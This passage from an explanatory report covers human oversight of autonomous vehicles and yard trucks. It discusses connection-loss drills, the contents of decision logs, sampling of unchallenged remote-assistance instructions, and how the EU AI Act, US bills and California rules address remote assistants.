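Connection drills should test losing the link before the truck's question arrives, while the operator is reading it, and just after she has answered. In each case, the truck should enter or stay in its fallback state and reject any old answer that arrives when the link returns. The operator's screen should show "connection lost" instead of the last image, which she could mistake for a live view. A slow connection should have its own drill, because a picture that is five seconds old looks normal.

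The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that driverless cars are often designed to pull off the road if they can't reach their remote staff in time. The office points out that this design assumes the car can pull off the road without their guidance. A drill should therefore include a place with no empty kerb.

### What the log has to contain

After a mistake, a reviewer needs to know what each side knew when it decided. The camera recording isn't enough, because the operator may have seen a smaller, later or frozen version of it. A useful log contains:

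- the instruction, who issued it and when, with all times from one clock
- the system's sensor readings, confidence, software version and map
- the image that the operator's screen displayed, and how old it was
- the exact question, the choices on offer, the answer and its stated source
- how many other requests the operator had open
- the fallback state, each escalation, and who released the vehicle on what evidence
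- what a later check found, as a separate entry that leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

Before reading the outcome, the reviewer should judge the decision from the entries made at the time. Otherwise the outcome will influence whether the decision looks sensible or careless.

Written answers to US senators on the website Newly Possible call data logs the "main eyewitness" when a driverless vehicle is in a collision. The legal minimum can be much narrower than the list above. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. A recording of only those 30 seconds would miss the Austin incident, in which the car didn't collide with anything, and the worst decision by Cruise's car, which came after the impact.

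### Changing the procedure

The company can use its logs to replace the guesses in its formula for when a challenge is worth making with measured values. With the earlier figures for the loading bay, a challenge stops being worthwhile when fewer than 10/(0.8 × 10,000) = 0.125% of the challenged orders are wrong. By the 3/n approximation, the company needs about 2,400 challenges without a justified one before it can stop asking that question. If the danger is hitting a person, with a loss of 1,000,000, it needs 240,000, so a year without a justified challenge is rarely enough evidence to stop asking about people.

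A company that does retire a challenge can keep the detector running silently and record when it would have triggered the challenge, so that a reviewer can check some of those cases. The retirement should also have an expiry date, so that it doesn't become a permanent exclusion like those that accumulate in computer security.

Repeated answers point to a missing sensor. If operators explain hundreds of stops with "steam from the valve", the company can connect the valve's controller to the trucks. The trucks would no longer need to ask whether the valve is venting, but they would still have to ask whether anyone is in the steam. After such a change, the company needs to run the planted tests again, because operators now know less that the trucks don't, and their habits may not have adjusted.

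### The cases nobody objected to

Reviewers who look only at challenges and overrides will see 35 of the yard's 50 wrong instructions. They will miss the other 15, which went unchallenged because they looked ordinary to both the truck and the operator. If engineers retrain the detector on the challenged cases, it will get better at judging the situations it already flags and its record will improve, but it may still miss wrong instructions like those 15.

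The remedy is to check instructions that nobody challenged. But with 15 errors among 9,915 unchallenged instructions, a random check of 500 would find none of the errors nearly half the time. Suppose ten of the errors are among 1,000 instructions that sent trucks close to people. Checking 500 of those would find five errors on average, and the company would double that count to estimate the total for the group. It still needs to check a smaller random sample of the other instructions, or it won't find any of the errors there.

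The EDPS recommends closer sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling can't replace a timely challenge, because sampling finds mistakes after they have taken effect. Evidence from outside the company, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses, helps because it can reveal mistakes that neither the software nor a remote agent detected.

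Reporting laws can introduce the same bias. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require reports after outcomes such as deaths, injuries that need hospital transport, airbag deployment, towing, or a collision with a vulnerable road user. No report would be required if a car passed a school bus because an agent gave a wrong answer, but hit nobody.

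### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Saghafian and colleagues summarize it, overseers must know what the system can and can't do, detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on it too much, and be able to stop or change its operation. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the context.

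These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

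The Markey report found that the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill covering where remote staff may work, their qualifications, latency and reporting. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced in January, would require companies to report unplanned stops as well as mileage and injuries. The data on unplanned stops would give outsiders a rough measure of how long vehicles spend in the fallback state.

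Two broader bills had moved a little further by mid-2026. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reports that the SELF DRIVE Act advanced by 12 votes to 11 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, though with so few votes it was probably in a subcommittee. The BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of driverless trucks to provide a documented *safety case* showing that the trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Despite its title, Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes a 62–2 vote on May 22 by a committee, not the full House.

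California has gone further. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that the state adopted on April 28. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the main duties on remote assistance, which also apply to vehicles in commercial service:

- The company must explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available.
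- Assistants need training, an assessment and certification for each type of request, and must be able to immobilize the vehicle.
- For driverless vehicles, the safety case must describe response times, average and maximum latency, and how the company tests its incident plans.

Assistants also need a valid driving licence, though the text doesn't specify an American one. An earlier draft would also have required them to hold a state permit, but the final version requires one only for people who drive remotely, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

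According to Digital Policy Alert, emergency provisions have been in force since July 1, 2026. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, far less time than dispatchers spent on hold during the San Francisco power cut. They also have two minutes to direct their cars out of an area officials have closed. In the testing rules, these duties cover vehicles under 10,001 pounds, which excludes heavy trucks.

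### Where the duties meet the known weaknesses

The EDPS paper covers automated decisions about people, such as whether they get benefits or credit. It doesn't cover robotics or interpret the law, but most of the weaknesses it lists also apply to control rooms.

| Weakness of human oversight | Article 14 | California's rules on remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| People defer to the machine | Overseers must be able to avoid over-reliance | Training and assessment |
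| They have too little time | Measures must suit the risk | A 30-second limit for emergency calls; for the vehicle's own requests, a description of response times |
| They can't intervene in practice | They must be able to stop or change the system | Assistants must be able to immobilize the vehicle |
| They don't know what to do | They must know the system's abilities and limits | Certification for each type of request, including escalation |
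| Managers discourage objections | A design duty can't prevent this | Training can't prevent this either |

The last weakness can undo the remedies for the others. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on benefits, staff were supposed to review the notices, but management set targets for how many they processed, and many employees passed them on without a proper review. A company that ranks its remote agents by speed puts them under similar but milder pressure. It can detect the effect by comparing how well agents catch planted errors before and after it sets a new target.

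The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs. Neither Article 14 nor California's section on remote assistants sets a maximum rate of wrong answers. An agent could hold the right licence and certificate, answer within seconds, and still wrongly tell a car that there is no active school bus.
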